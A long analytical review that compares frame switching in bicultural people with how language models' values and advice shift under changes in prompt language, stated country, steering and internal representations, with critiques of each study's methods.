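| Cultures learned separately | Shift towards the cue | Shift away from the cue |

The top right of the table is the most useful place to look because the two lines of research lead to different predictions there. Someone who grew up in a mixed home and feels torn between cultures should not respond to cues if she has only one frame. But if reactance fully explains contrastive shifts, she should move away from the cued culture, like anyone else who feels conflict. The answer may also bear on language models, which take in text from many cultures together, if their training resembles such a childhood.

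### Being, feeling and seeming coherent

A person can switch cultural frames and still have coherent values. Her values are coherent if one set of priorities explains her choices in different settings, once we allow for the different circumstances. Feeling coherent, or seeming so to others, doesn't guarantee this. She may feel coherent because she never notices her contradictions, or seem coherent to colleagues who never see her with her family. Surveys of bicultural people mostly measure whether they feel or seem coherent.

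Zhang and Noels's team came closest to measuring coherence with a questionnaire. Bicultural Canadians rated themselves on 40 personality traits in one role and then in another, such as with a parent and with a friend. The correlation between a person's two sets of ratings was their consistency score. The researchers then checked whether this score was related to two parts of bicultural identity integration (BII), feeling like a blend of two cultures and feeling conflict between them.

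| Participants | Number | Correlation of consistency with blending | Correlation of consistency with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Canadians | 81 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| East Asian Canadians | 101 | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| Latino Canadians | 70 | 0.11 | −0.26 |
| Canadians of various non-European backgrounds | 163 | 0.06 | −0.21 |

People with more integrated identities described themselves as slightly more consistent. Weighted by group size, the average correlation with consistency is about 0.15 for blending and −0.20 for conflict, so they account for about 2% and 4% of the differences in consistency. Zhang and colleagues discuss why blending seemed to matter more in some groups and conflict in others, but samples this small would often produce such differences by chance.

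In a fourth study, 186 students in Toronto answered pairs of opposite questions, such as whether they were shy and whether they were sociable. BII did not significantly predict how much they contradicted themselves about their personality. Those who felt more harmony contradicted themselves slightly less about their self-worth.

Latino Canadians had an average consistency of 0.64, and European Canadians, whom the researchers included as people with only one culture, had 0.61. Having two cultures therefore did not make the Latino participants less consistent. The European Canadians also described themselves rather differently with a parent and with a friend. East Asian Canadians scored lower, at 0.47. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to *dialectical* beliefs, which are common in East Asian traditions and lead people to expect change and tolerate contradiction.

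Zhang and colleagues also propose that BII affects consistency through dialectical beliefs, because people who reconcile their cultures become less accepting of contradiction. The evidence for this is partly circular, since one statement on their scale of dialectical beliefs, "I often change the way I am, depending on who I am with", is close to the definition of inconsistency across roles. They acknowledge that the influence could also run the other way, so that people who tolerate contradiction feel less need to integrate their cultures.

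People high in BII say they are somewhat more consistent, yet in the priming experiments they changed their answers with the cue. The two methods probably measure different things. A person can be equally cheerful and careful with all her friends and still explain strangers' behaviour differently after seeing a picture of the Great Wall. She may not know that she does this, in which case a questionnaire about her own consistency would not reveal it.

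Bicultural people can seem less authentic to others when they switch. In the second experiment of *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit*, Canadians read about Miguel Wong, a fictional graduate student with a Chinese father and a Mexican mother. One version of the text described him as calm, rational and introverted with Chinese people, and as energetic, original and extraverted with Mexicans. A second described him as the same with both, and a third left out his behaviour. Readers rated his authenticity from 1 to 7. The average was 4.18 when he switched, 5.23 when the text left out his behaviour, and 6.14 when he stayed the same.

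Readers who found Miguel less authentic also found him less likeable, trustworthy and warm. Switching also lowered ratings of his competence, but not because he seemed less authentic. The largest gap, between 4.18 and 6.14, is probably inflated because the version in which he stayed the same listed "consistent" among his traits. The gap of about one point between the switching version and the one with no information doesn't have this problem and is still large (*d* = 0.98).

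Nothing in the description suggests that Miguel's values changed. He is livelier with one side of his family than the other, but so are many people with only one culture. The readers distrusted him for a difference in manner, which is not evidence that people who switch have incoherent values. They would have had better reason to distrust him if he had made conflicting promises to the Chinese and Mexican sides.

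In the first experiment, bicultural people recalled how authentic they had felt and rated it on a 7-point scale. The average was 4.37 for those who wrote about behaving differently because of the cultural group they were with, 4.99 for those who wrote about behaving the same with both groups, and 5.29 for those who wrote about how their mornings differ from their evenings. But feeling influenced by other people lowers the score on this scale, and the first group had been asked to describe a time when the people around them affected their behaviour, so some of the difference follows from the instructions. Participants also reported whether they had acted in line with their values, which bears more directly on coherence, but the researchers combined these answers with the rest.

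The researchers found no sign that switching felt less inauthentic to people with certain kinds of bicultural identity. But in three experiments reported in *Feeling at Home in Two Cultural Worlds* (Mok, 2022), Asian Americans low in BII felt untrue to themselves when they conformed to the norms of an Asian or American setting, while those high in BII did not. The earlier experiment, with only about 40 people in each condition, may have been too small to detect such a difference. The studies also tested different things, since a person can conform to one culture's norms without thinking about how she behaves in the other.

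Mok traced the feeling of inauthenticity to a sense that the setting excluded one of the person's identities. Encouraging people low in BII to be kind to themselves counteracted the feeling. They still conformed, though, and a moment of self-kindness is very unlikely to have reorganised their values. If people can feel more authentic while doing the same thing for the same reasons, feeling authentic is a poor measure of whether those reasons fit together.

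Findings on wellbeing are even less direct as evidence. Garcha and colleagues' 2025 review covered eleven studies of frame switching with 2,657 participants in total. In every study that used interviews or focus groups, participants described benefits, such as closer family relationships and easier working lives, and in more than half of these studies they also described inner conflict. Researchers who used questionnaires or experiments found only harms. Interviewers can ask about benefits that a depression scale doesn't measure, such as getting on better with a relative.

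Most of the correlations between switching and harm are modest. Among 1,143 Canadians from immigrant backgrounds, those who switched more reported lower mood (*r* = 0.17) and more anxiety (*r* = 0.16). Among 870 Hispanic Americans, the correlation between switching and low mood was 0.37. The review also lists correlations of −0.95 with self-esteem and −0.97 with life satisfaction among 21 people in Luxembourg, which are too strong to be credible. Where a study had not reported a correlation, Garcha and colleagues calculated one from the means and standard deviations of the two questionnaires. Means and standard deviations can't show whether the people who switched most had low self-esteem, so the Luxembourg results are best ignored.

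Discrimination could explain part of the remaining link between switching and low mood. The Canadians who switched more also felt that their ethnic group faced more discrimination (*r* = 0.20), and people who face discrimination have reasons both to hide one of their cultures and to feel low. If the correlation between discrimination and low mood were 0.4, discrimination alone would produce a correlation of 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08 between switching and low mood, about half of what the researchers found. The broader claim that people adapt best when they keep both cultures is also in doubt. *Revisiting the Integration Hypothesis*, a set of meta-analyses in Psychological Science, found that the way people relate to their two cultures plays only a limited role in how well they adapt.

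To study coherence itself, researchers would have to look at choices. They could ask bicultural people the same difficult questions twice, with cues to a different culture each time, and include cases like the earlier one about a job abroad and an ageing parent. In a third session, without cues, they could show each person the answers that had changed and ask her to explain them. Some people might dismiss one answer as a mistake. Others might defend both with a principle, such as that a parent's needs count for more when no one else can meet them. The researchers could then test the principle on new cases under both sets of cues. If a person's choices fit the principle under both, she has been applying one set of values to different circumstances. If her choices still change with the cues instead, she came up with the principle afterwards to make sense of them.

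## Experiments that change the language or stated country in a model's prompt

Researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times, changing only the language of the prompt or the country it mentions. In most of these experiments, naming a country moves a model's answers towards those of the people who live there more reliably than writing in their language does. Changing the language often alters the answers too, but the direction depends on the model and the question. On several moral questions, models' answers vary much less across these prompts than people's answers do across countries.

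### Tasks borrowed from cultural psychology

The closest parallel to the bilingual studies is the 2025 experiment by Lu and colleagues, who tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers ran each task 100 times in each language, English and Chinese, and reset the model every time.

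Some tasks measured social orientation, which is how far someone puts their own goals before the group's. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group". They also chose between pairs of circles, with more overlap meaning a closer tie to family or colleagues. Other tasks measured cognitive style. In one, which resembles the fish task, the models rated how much a person's behaviour came from personality or from the surroundings. In another, they judged the argument that cigarettes must be healthy because they are made of plants and all things made of plants are healthy. The conclusion follows from the premises but is absurd. In a third, they estimated the probability of changes, such as two children who fight in kindergarten becoming lovers as adults.

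Both models' answers were closer to the typical Chinese pattern when the tasks were in Chinese. The models chose circles with more overlap, gave more weight to the situation, rejected the absurd but valid argument more often, and expected more change. Two of the researchers told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. The language also affected business advice. In an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT leaned towards an insurance slogan about the customer's own peace of mind when prompted in English, and towards one about the family's future when prompted in Chinese.

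Lu and colleagues then kept the prompt in English and added the sentence "You are an average person born and living in China." The models' answers became much like those they usually gave in Chinese. This sentence tells the model to answer as someone else, whereas a student who sees a picture of the Great Wall still answers for herself. Anyone who knows how Chinese people tend to respond could follow the instruction without changing their own values.

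The experiment also provides less information than you might expect from 200 runs per task. According to Sun and Wang, Lu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0. At that setting, repeated runs tend to give the same or nearly the same answer, so 100 runs provide far less information than answers from 100 people. Most tasks also had only 4 to 12 items. If the Chinese wording of one item out of four raises its rating by a point, the average rises by a quarter of a point however often researchers repeat the test.

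Lu and colleagues did not publish their items, so Sun and Wang adapted or wrote 30 to 60 for each main task. They tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ERNIE 4.5, and found little overall effect of language. In one task, models rated how likely a situation was to improve, from 0 to 1. Chinese prompts raised the estimate by only 0.005, while a remark that people often grow and change raised it by 0.165. In the attribution task, language had a significant effect on three models, but Qwen's ratings shifted in the opposite direction from those of GPT and ERNIE.

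Sun and Wang's results are weaker evidence against Lu and colleagues than they look. Sun and Wang replaced Lu and colleagues' collectivism scales with a task about improvement, but whether someone expects a quarrel to end has little to do with loyalty to a group. In their sample prompt, they tell models not to assume anything about cultural background and to give a neutral rating when the scenario lacks detail, which discourages the kind of answer a cultural cue would affect. They also say that in the attribution scenarios they told models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which could have hidden any effect of the language itself. Still, if prompt language reliably triggered a cultural frame, one would expect clearer effects than these across eight models.

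Hu and colleagues got mixed results in January 2026 with a wider set of tasks. They tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, along with an image generator from each company for the drawing tasks. The table averages the results for both companies' models. The expected direction is based on differences that earlier research found between East Asians and North Americans.

| Measure | Expected with Chinese prompts | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Match with people |
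|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a drawn landscape | More | 8.91 | 10.71 | Yes |
| Objects mentioned when describing a scene | More | 10.90 | 10.06 | Reversed |
| Blaming the individual (1–7) | Less | 4.74 | 4.68 | Yes |
| Blaming the group or situation (1–7) | More | 2.93 | 3.05 | Yes |
| Pairing things by relationship, such as seagull and sky | More | 7.04 | 7.10 | No difference |
| Wanting to feel excited | Less | 4.52 | 4.12 | Yes |
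| Wanting to feel calm | More | 4.93 | 4.72 | Reversed |

The attribution task followed the human pattern, but the shifts were only 1% and 2% of the scale, compared with 9% in the original fish experiment in Hong Kong, and only ERNIE's ratings of individual blame changed. The emotion results also fit a cultural explanation poorly. English prompts raised ratings for both calm and excitement, whereas a Western frame should have favoured excitement over calm. In English, ERNIE gave calm feelings the maximum rating in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which rewards a relentlessly positive assistant.

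The result for pairing looks like a failure to switch, but it hides two large shifts that cancel out. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, the reverse of the human pattern. Given the averages in the table, GPT-4o must have scored about 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English, which follows the human pattern. The same calculation that separated the effects in the footbridge experiment gives

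effect of Chinese: (1.60 − 1.48) / 2 = 0.06

effect of using the language that is not the developer's own: (1.60 + 1.48) / 2 = 1.54.

Each model paired things by relationship more often in the language that presumably made up less of its training. Two models are far too few to establish a foreign-language effect, since GPT-4o and ERNIE differ in many other ways. But someone who had tested only GPT-4o would probably have concluded that Chinese prompts activate a Chinese way of thinking.

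### Separating the language from the country

A prompt in Hindi also suggests that the user is Indian, so an apparent effect of language could be an effect of nationality. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) separated the two in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The audit gave the models ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, the user feels nothing for the person her family wants her to marry. In another, the user has a job offer abroad but is the eldest child of ageing parents who need support.

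The audit covered ten countries. Some prompts were in English and others in the country's main language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

| Language of the prompt | Country stated? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| English | No | 4.23 |
| Local | No | 3.94 |
| Local | Yes | 3.74 |
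| English | Yes | 3.71 |

In English prompts, stating the country lowered the score by 0.52 points. Once the prompt stated the country, the language made almost no difference on average, though the results for individual models were less uniform. In the next table, negative numbers mean more collectivist advice.

| Model | Effect of stating the country, in English (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Effect of the local language, with the country stated (points) |
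|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.55 | −1.35 to 0.13 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.61 | −1.28 to −0.06 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.21 | −1.86 to −0.72 | +0.14 |

All three effects of country are medium to large, but Claude's could be zero. The intervals are wide because the condition without a country had only ten answers per model. Jeripity Venkata also gave the scoring models the user's country, so they might have rated the same advice as more collectivist when the stated country was Nigeria.

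The Nigerian prompts provide a check on this. They were all in English, so the ones that did not state a country had the same text as the prompts for the United States. The advice scored 4.17 when the scoring models were told the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they were told the user was American. This difference is small, so the scoring probably explains little of the country effect, at least for Nigeria. Adding "I am from Nigeria" to the prompt lowered the score from 4.17 to about 3.78, a drop of about a tenth of the scale. This is the cleanest estimate of a country effect in the audit, because the language and the scoring instructions stayed the same.

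The language effects are much less certain. In the local language, Claude's advice became slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, each by 3.5% of the scale. With three models, the usual correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold for *p* from 0.05 to about 0.017. Claude's result (0.017) is right at that threshold and Gemini's (0.034) is above it. GPT-5.4's advice shifted in the same direction as Gemini's and about two-thirds as far. The data are too noisy to tell these two models apart, although Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds to the country and not to the language.

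When prompts didn't state a country, much of the effect of language came from Hindi. Advice in Hindi averaged 3.15, while advice in the other seven local languages averaged between 3.90 and 4.10. Jeripity Venkata used Google Translate and suggests that formal Hindi may sound more deferential than everyday English. However, advice averaged 3.05 when users wrote in English and said they were from India, so a similar result occurred without Hindi. Hindi prompts may have had their effect simply by indicating that the user was Indian.

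None of the cues removed the models' emphasis on personal choice. All four averages were on the individualist side of the scale, and one of the scoring models separately rated the advice at about 4.6 out of 5 for autonomy. The main exception was the dilemma about challenging a manager, where the models tended to recommend caution.

Jeripity Venkata also reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local people's values, but this figure is unreliable. He took those values from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions, and converted each country's average answer to a scale from 1 to 5. Several countries scored exactly 1 or 5. A national average can reach the end of a scale only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer, so the conversion more likely ranked countries against one another. He also cites question 31 as the source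 for obedience, but the survey lists obedience among the qualities for children in questions 7 to 17. These problems affect his finding that models treat Japanese users as more collectivist than they are, but not the comparisons between prompts.

Even a solid country effect could occur without a change in the models' values. The eldest child's parents may depend on her much more in a country with few pensions and little public care, so a model that gives their needs the same weight everywhere should advise her differently there. Researchers could test this explanation by describing the parents' income, their health and the care available to them. If the stated country still changed the advice, different circumstances would be a less plausible explanation, and a change of values or a stereotype a more plausible one.

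### How close models come to the people of a country

In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Bulté and Rigouts Terryn made the broadest comparison of language models with real populations. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen, on 63 items from the World Values Survey and psychologist Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module. They paired 11 languages with 11 countries and collected 332,640 responses.

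The main analysis compares three kinds of prompt. The first is in the local language and asks for the perspective of a human. The second is also in the local language but asks for a national perspective, such as that of a Turkish person. The third is in English and asks for the same national perspectives. The researchers calculated correlations between models' answers and people's. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

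| Cue | Hofstede's dimensions, across countries | World Values Survey questions, across countries | All the survey answers for the cued country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Language and nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Nationality, in English | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The first two columns of numbers show whether a model rates something higher for the countries where people rate it higher. The match was closest when the prompt stated a nationality in English, and adding the local language made it worse. Language did affect the models' answers, which on the survey questions varied almost as much between languages as between nationalities stated in English. But the variation between languages had little to do with how the countries differ.

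The last column compares a model's whole set of answers with those of people in the cued country. Most of the match was present even when the prompt cued a different country, with an average correlation of about 0.39. Using the country's language added 0.08, and stating the nationality added 0.16 with or without the language.

Whichever language or country the prompt used, the models' answers were usually closest to those of people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked in English for an Indian person's perspective, the answers correlated at 0.20 with those of Indians and 0.72 with those of Americans. The models from China and from the French company Mistral had the same tendency, so American companies' post-training can't be the whole explanation, although developers elsewhere may train their models in similar ways or on similar text.

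Religion was one of the subjects on which the models' answers changed most. On a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), Egyptians average 1.03 and Japanese people 3.26. When language was the only cue, the models averaged 1.89 in Arabic and 3.09 in Japanese. When the prompt was in English and stated a nationality, they averaged 1.08 for Egyptian and 2.99 for Japanese. The pattern did not hold for every model, since DeepSeek rated religion as less important in Arabic (3.50) than in Chinese (3.00).

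Other answers hardly changed. The models nearly always put the environment before economic growth, and they rated homosexuality as justifiable in most settings, though people's views on it vary widely between countries. When asked to choose up to five qualities children should learn, the models included tolerance 92% of the time and obedience 6%, compared with 64% and 24% for people. Even for Egypt, where 56% of people choose obedience, the models chose it only 11% of the time.

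A model can also respond to a cultural cue without showing much accurate knowledge of the culture. Asked to answer as a Russian, Llama sometimes began with "Comrade". Gemini, answering as a Dutch person about an ideal job, described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. The survey answers suggest a similar problem. When the models answered in English as an Arab person, their answers matched those of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) more closely than those of Egyptians (0.48), the only Arab population in the comparison. Missing data may partly explain this, since Egyptians were not asked several of the questions about sex. The result is also consistent with the models drawing on a broad idea of the Middle East.

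A cue may lead a model to express a stereotype of a culture instead of the values its members hold, as can happen with bilingual people. A model that has learned about Egyptians mainly from outsiders' writing will switch to a caricature, and may then give a user in Cairo worse advice than if it had not switched.

### Abortion, religion and politics

The models that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested are now old. A 2026 forum post, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. The author asked each model to score topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society", and took 20 samples per topic in each language.

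Prompts in Arabic generally lowered the scores for abortion, homosexuality and premarital sex, and raised the scores for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech stayed fairly stable across languages. Chinese prompts gave relatively high scores for homosexuality with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, so the models' answers are not always more conservative in languages other than English. The average standard deviation between languages was 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6, compared with 4.2 for each of the two smaller models, but the difference between the models was not significant.

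These results suggest that language still affects newer models' answers on moral questions, but the question's wording makes the results hard to interpret. The question does not specify a society, so a model asked in Arabic may assume an Arab one and estimate how well abortion fits in there, which would be an answer to a different question. The phrase also combines two judgments, since something can be important without being positive. The author warns that the scores do not prove that a model has a coherent value system for each language. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models that may respond differently.

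The language of a prompt can matter more than the user's stated identity on political subjects. *The Social Impact of Generative LLM-Based AI* (2024) reports that ChatGPT gave very different answers about politically sensitive terms in Chinese and in English. For customs such as table manners, language mattered less than stated identity. Answers in Burmese differed relatively little from those in English, perhaps because the model was trained on so little Burmese text that it relied on English sources.

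Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, describes more recent findings that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. She also cites evidence from a study in Nature that Chinese state-controlled media enters training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. The text available in a language depends on who can publish in it, so a model may pick up a government's position from Chinese text even if many Chinese speakers disagree with it.

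A prompt's language also doesn't always match the user's culture. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Zhang points out that many people in Singapore and Malaysia use English, although most English training text comes from more individualist countries such as the United States. If English prompts make answers more individualist, these users get advice shaped by another culture. Stating their country might help, but only if the model has enough information about it.

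### Translation, refusals and forced answers

Translation is as much of a problem here as in the bilingual studies. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn used official translations where they could and had native speakers check the prompts, but some questions still differed. The English survey asks about casual sex, the German version about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version about sex outside marriage. Someone could reasonably approve of one and not the others. A match between a model's answers and people's answers doesn't rule this out, because people in each country answered the same translations.

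A model may also work less well in some languages. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) gives this as a drawback of changing the prompt language, since much of the training data is in English. It studies an alternative called *cultural prompting*, which names a culture in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. This requires no translation, so if both methods shift a model's answers in the same way, poor translation is a less likely cause.

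Refusals can distort a comparison because they are not random. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn got usable answers to 93.5% of their prompts overall, but only about 77% for GPT-4 and 76% for GPT-3.5. Abortion was among the questions with the fewest usable answers. When asked for a human's perspective, GPT-4 gave usable answers 91% of the time in English but 36% in Persian. In the forum test, Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi.

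Leaving out refusals can create a false difference between languages. Suppose a model would score a topic at 20 half the time and 60 the other half in both English and Hindi, so the true average is 40 in each. If it refuses in Hindi whenever it would have answered 20, its remaining Hindi answers average 60, and the languages appear to differ by 20 points. Researchers should therefore report refusals for each question in each language, not just leave them out.

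Models do not always answer a questionnaire as if they were human. When asked how important leisure was in its life, GPT-4 sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", on the grounds that an artificial intelligence does not need leisure. Averaging these answers mixes two perspectives and represents neither. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn avoided this problem by leaving out prompts without a stated perspective. However, when a prompt asks for the perspective of a human or a Brazilian, the answer is not straightforward evidence of what guides the model when it has no assigned role.

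Forced choices can hide the most important part of an answer. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked for a number without an explanation because they needed comparable answers. A model that would have written "it depends on whether the parents can manage alone" has to choose a 3 or a 4. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, Chinese prompts produced more "it depends" answers and more ranges in place of single numbers. A format that allows only one number would miss that difference. It would also make it impossible to tell whether a model applies one principle to different circumstances, since the principle would appear only in the explanation.

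The order of the options can also affect a model's answers. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite evidence that models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first. They always listed the 11 qualities for children in the same order, with faith and obedience near the end, and the models rarely chose either. The order is unlikely to be the main reason, because determination also came late in the list and the models chose it 74% of the time. Shuffling the options would be an easy way to find out whether the order had an effect.

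### From survey answers to advice and action

A model's rating of a value may not predict its advice. A questionnaire about obedience makes its subject obvious, so a model can give the answer that its training associates with such questionnaires. Jeripity Venkata used dilemmas for this reason. But the dilemmas describe families who press the user to give in, and a model may side with a distressed user whatever it would otherwise advise about duty to parents. Researchers could check for this by having the parent describe the same conflict and ask for advice.

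Real conversations are another source of evidence. Jeripity Venkata cites an Anthropic analysis of 308,000 conversations, in which Claude expressed values in about 35% of exchanges and emphasised personal autonomy. Comparing such conversations across languages would show how models respond when nobody is testing them. But people bring different problems in Hindi than in English, so researchers would have to match the conversations by subject.

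Advice may not predict action either. In the experiment with bilingual people in India, English changed how much work people did for money but hardly changed the motives they reported, so a survey would have missed most of the effect. Models now carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so researchers could give a model access to a user's calendar in which a work trip clashes with a parent's hospital appointment, and record which it moves. They could vary the language of the instructions and the user's country separately, while keeping the parent's condition and the consequences of missing the trip the same.

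## Evidence from inside models: shared or separate representations of cultures

Psychologists have to infer from bicultural people's answers whether they switch between cultural frames or blend them. Researchers who have a language model's weights can also record the computation behind an answer, change part of it, and see whether the answer changes. They have used these methods to study whether models use the same concepts across languages and whether a cue brings out cultural knowledge the model already has, but few have studied values this way.

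### How researchers find a representation and test it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called the model's internal state, and passes it to the next layer. A representation is a pattern in these numbers that accompanies some feature of the text, such as being in French or being about someone's parents. The pattern may be in a few individual units, called neurons, or in many numbers that change together in a particular combination, called a direction.

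Researchers often find a direction by subtraction. For example, they give a model many questions that start with "I live in Turkey" and the same questions without that sentence, then calculate

direction = average state with the sentence − average state without it.

Finding a representation of a culture inside a model does not prove that the model uses it. To test this, researchers intervene while the model is answering. They can add the direction that represents the culture to the model's internal state (steering), copy an internal state from one prompt to another (patching), or set chosen neurons to zero. If the answer changes as predicted, and an equally large random change has little effect, the representation probably contributes to the answer.

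### Do models use the same concepts in every language?

Anthropic investigated whether Claude has a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" inside it or a common core across languages. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same representations of smallness and oppositeness were active each time. These led to a representation of largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the prompt.

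The researchers tested this by replacing the representation of "opposite" with one of "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in all three languages. They could also change "small" to "hot", or change only the language of the answer. They had to make the "synonym" representation about six times as strong as it was in the English prompt, so they had probably not captured the whole mechanism. Still, an English representation would probably not work in Chinese if the model handled the two languages separately.

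The shared concepts may be closer to English than to other languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, translated the internal states of four open models into the words they most resembled. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water" and "lake" appeared in the middle layers before the French ones. Small grammatical words such as "du" did not show this pattern. When the models wrote Mandarin, the share of words that appeared first in English ranged from 41% in Aya, which had the most multilingual training, to 71% in Gemma. The researchers could also steer the topic best with directions derived from English, even when the output was in another language.

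This doesn't show that the models think in English sentences, because the method has to match every state to some word. A concept that belongs to no language will look English if its strongest connections are to English words. Anthropic's researchers found stronger connections to English words in Claude. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared representations also form in models trained without English or any dominant language, so English can't be the only reason for the sharing.

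*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) argues instead that models depend on the input language for internal processing as well as for output. Part of its evidence is that GPT and Gemini answered questions better in the original language than in English translation. But when a question is in Korean, the language is also a clue that the answer concerns Korea, and translation weakens that clue. A model that shares concepts across languages could therefore show the same result.

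### Shared concepts with different weights

A model could have one concept of duty to parents and still give it more weight in one context than in another. In the earlier dilemma about a job abroad and ageing parents, for example, the model might represent the parents' need and the benefit of the job on a scale from 0 to 10, multiply each by a weight, and recommend staying if the weighted need is larger.

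| Situation | Parents' need × weight | Benefit of job × weight | Difference | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 6 × 0.7 | 5 × 0.3 | 2.7 | Stay |
| Context B | 6 × 0.4 | 5 × 0.6 | −0.6 | Go |
| Context A, with good public care | 2 × 0.7 | 5 × 0.3 | −0.1 | Go |

The numbers are made up, and a real model may not compute anything this simple. But all three rows use the same concepts, so we can't tell from shared concepts whether the weights are shared. The second and third rows lead to the same advice, but in the second the values have changed, while in the third the model has applied one principle to different circumstances.

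An intervention could in principle distinguish these two. If researchers copied the representation of the parents' need from the first row into the third, the advice should change back to staying. Copying it into the second row should make no difference, because the need there is already the same.

Some evidence from models' answers fits the idea of shared concepts with different weights. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared 13 open models in six languages and found that their moral judgments differed considerably between languages, while the reasoning behind them was much more alike. But models may write similar reasons for judgments they reached in some other way, so this is weaker evidence than an intervention would be.

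### Bringing out knowledge of a culture

GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a model can have local knowledge that the language alone doesn't bring out. Research on people makes a similar distinction between ideas that are available in memory and ideas that are accessible.

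Veselovsky and colleagues tested whether changing Gemma 2 9B internally could replace the missing cue. In English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, they asked the model questions that had two possible answers, one of them American. The table shows how often it chose the answer that fitted the culture.

| Type of question | Language only | Language and steering | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
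| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Cultural questions written by another model | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge | 75% | 77% | 86% |

Steering closed about two-thirds of the gap between the first and last columns for cities, but only about a sixth for CulturalBench. A direction derived only from questions about names also raised the result for cities to 67%, so it must represent something broader than names. The researchers found a similar improvement when they averaged the directions of other cultures and offered options from several countries. This makes it less likely that the direction meant little more than "not American", which was possible when the other answer was always American.

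When the prompt stated the country, the model's stories became more alike, with an average similarity of 0.37 compared with 0.33 when language was the only cue. With steering, the average similarity was 0.34, and a language model acting as judge rated the steered stories less stereotyped than those written with the country stated. At least on these measures, a model can be made to express a culture without caricaturing it.

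Without a cultural cue, models seem to default to an English-speaking country. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,261 English scenarios about customs in 75 countries and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. Naming the United States changed the models' internal state less than naming any other country did. Names that changed the state more also tended to improve the answers more (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65). *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) also found an Anglophone default, and brought out rarer cultural concepts by changing internal features.

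Arif and colleagues then added false statements about customs to the prompts. In Indonesia, for example, people usually put a gift aside to open later, but the prompt said that they open it immediately. They compared the models' advice with the real custom, and then blocked the tokens after the user's message from drawing on the false statement inside the model.

| Share of advice that fitted the real custom | Llama | Gemma |
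|---|---|---|
| Country stated | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| Country and false custom stated | 18.0% | 14.2% |
| Same prompt, false custom blocked in every layer | 58.0% | 66.5% |

Blocking a sentence in every layer is close to deleting it from the prompt, so the recovery in the last row is expected. But blocking it in only four of Llama's layers had 73% as much effect, and blocking it in only six of Gemma's had 86% as much. This suggests that the false custom takes effect at a particular stage of processing and doesn't remove what the model had learned about the country.

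The models' judgments of the false custom depended more on how the prompt presented it than on what they had learned. Only 5% of Qwen's answers matched the real custom when the prompt attributed the false one to a guide to local customs, compared with 91% when the user expressed doubt about it. A model's answers can therefore change greatly because it defers to the prompt, without any change in its values.

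Knowledge may also fail to reach the output for other reasons. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) studied mythology in 18 open models and found knowledge that was present internally but suppressed when the model produced its answer. It contrasts this with a study in which the representations of less documented cultures were entangled with those of dominant ones. Both can happen in the same model, so a model may keep some cultural knowledge separate and blend the rest.

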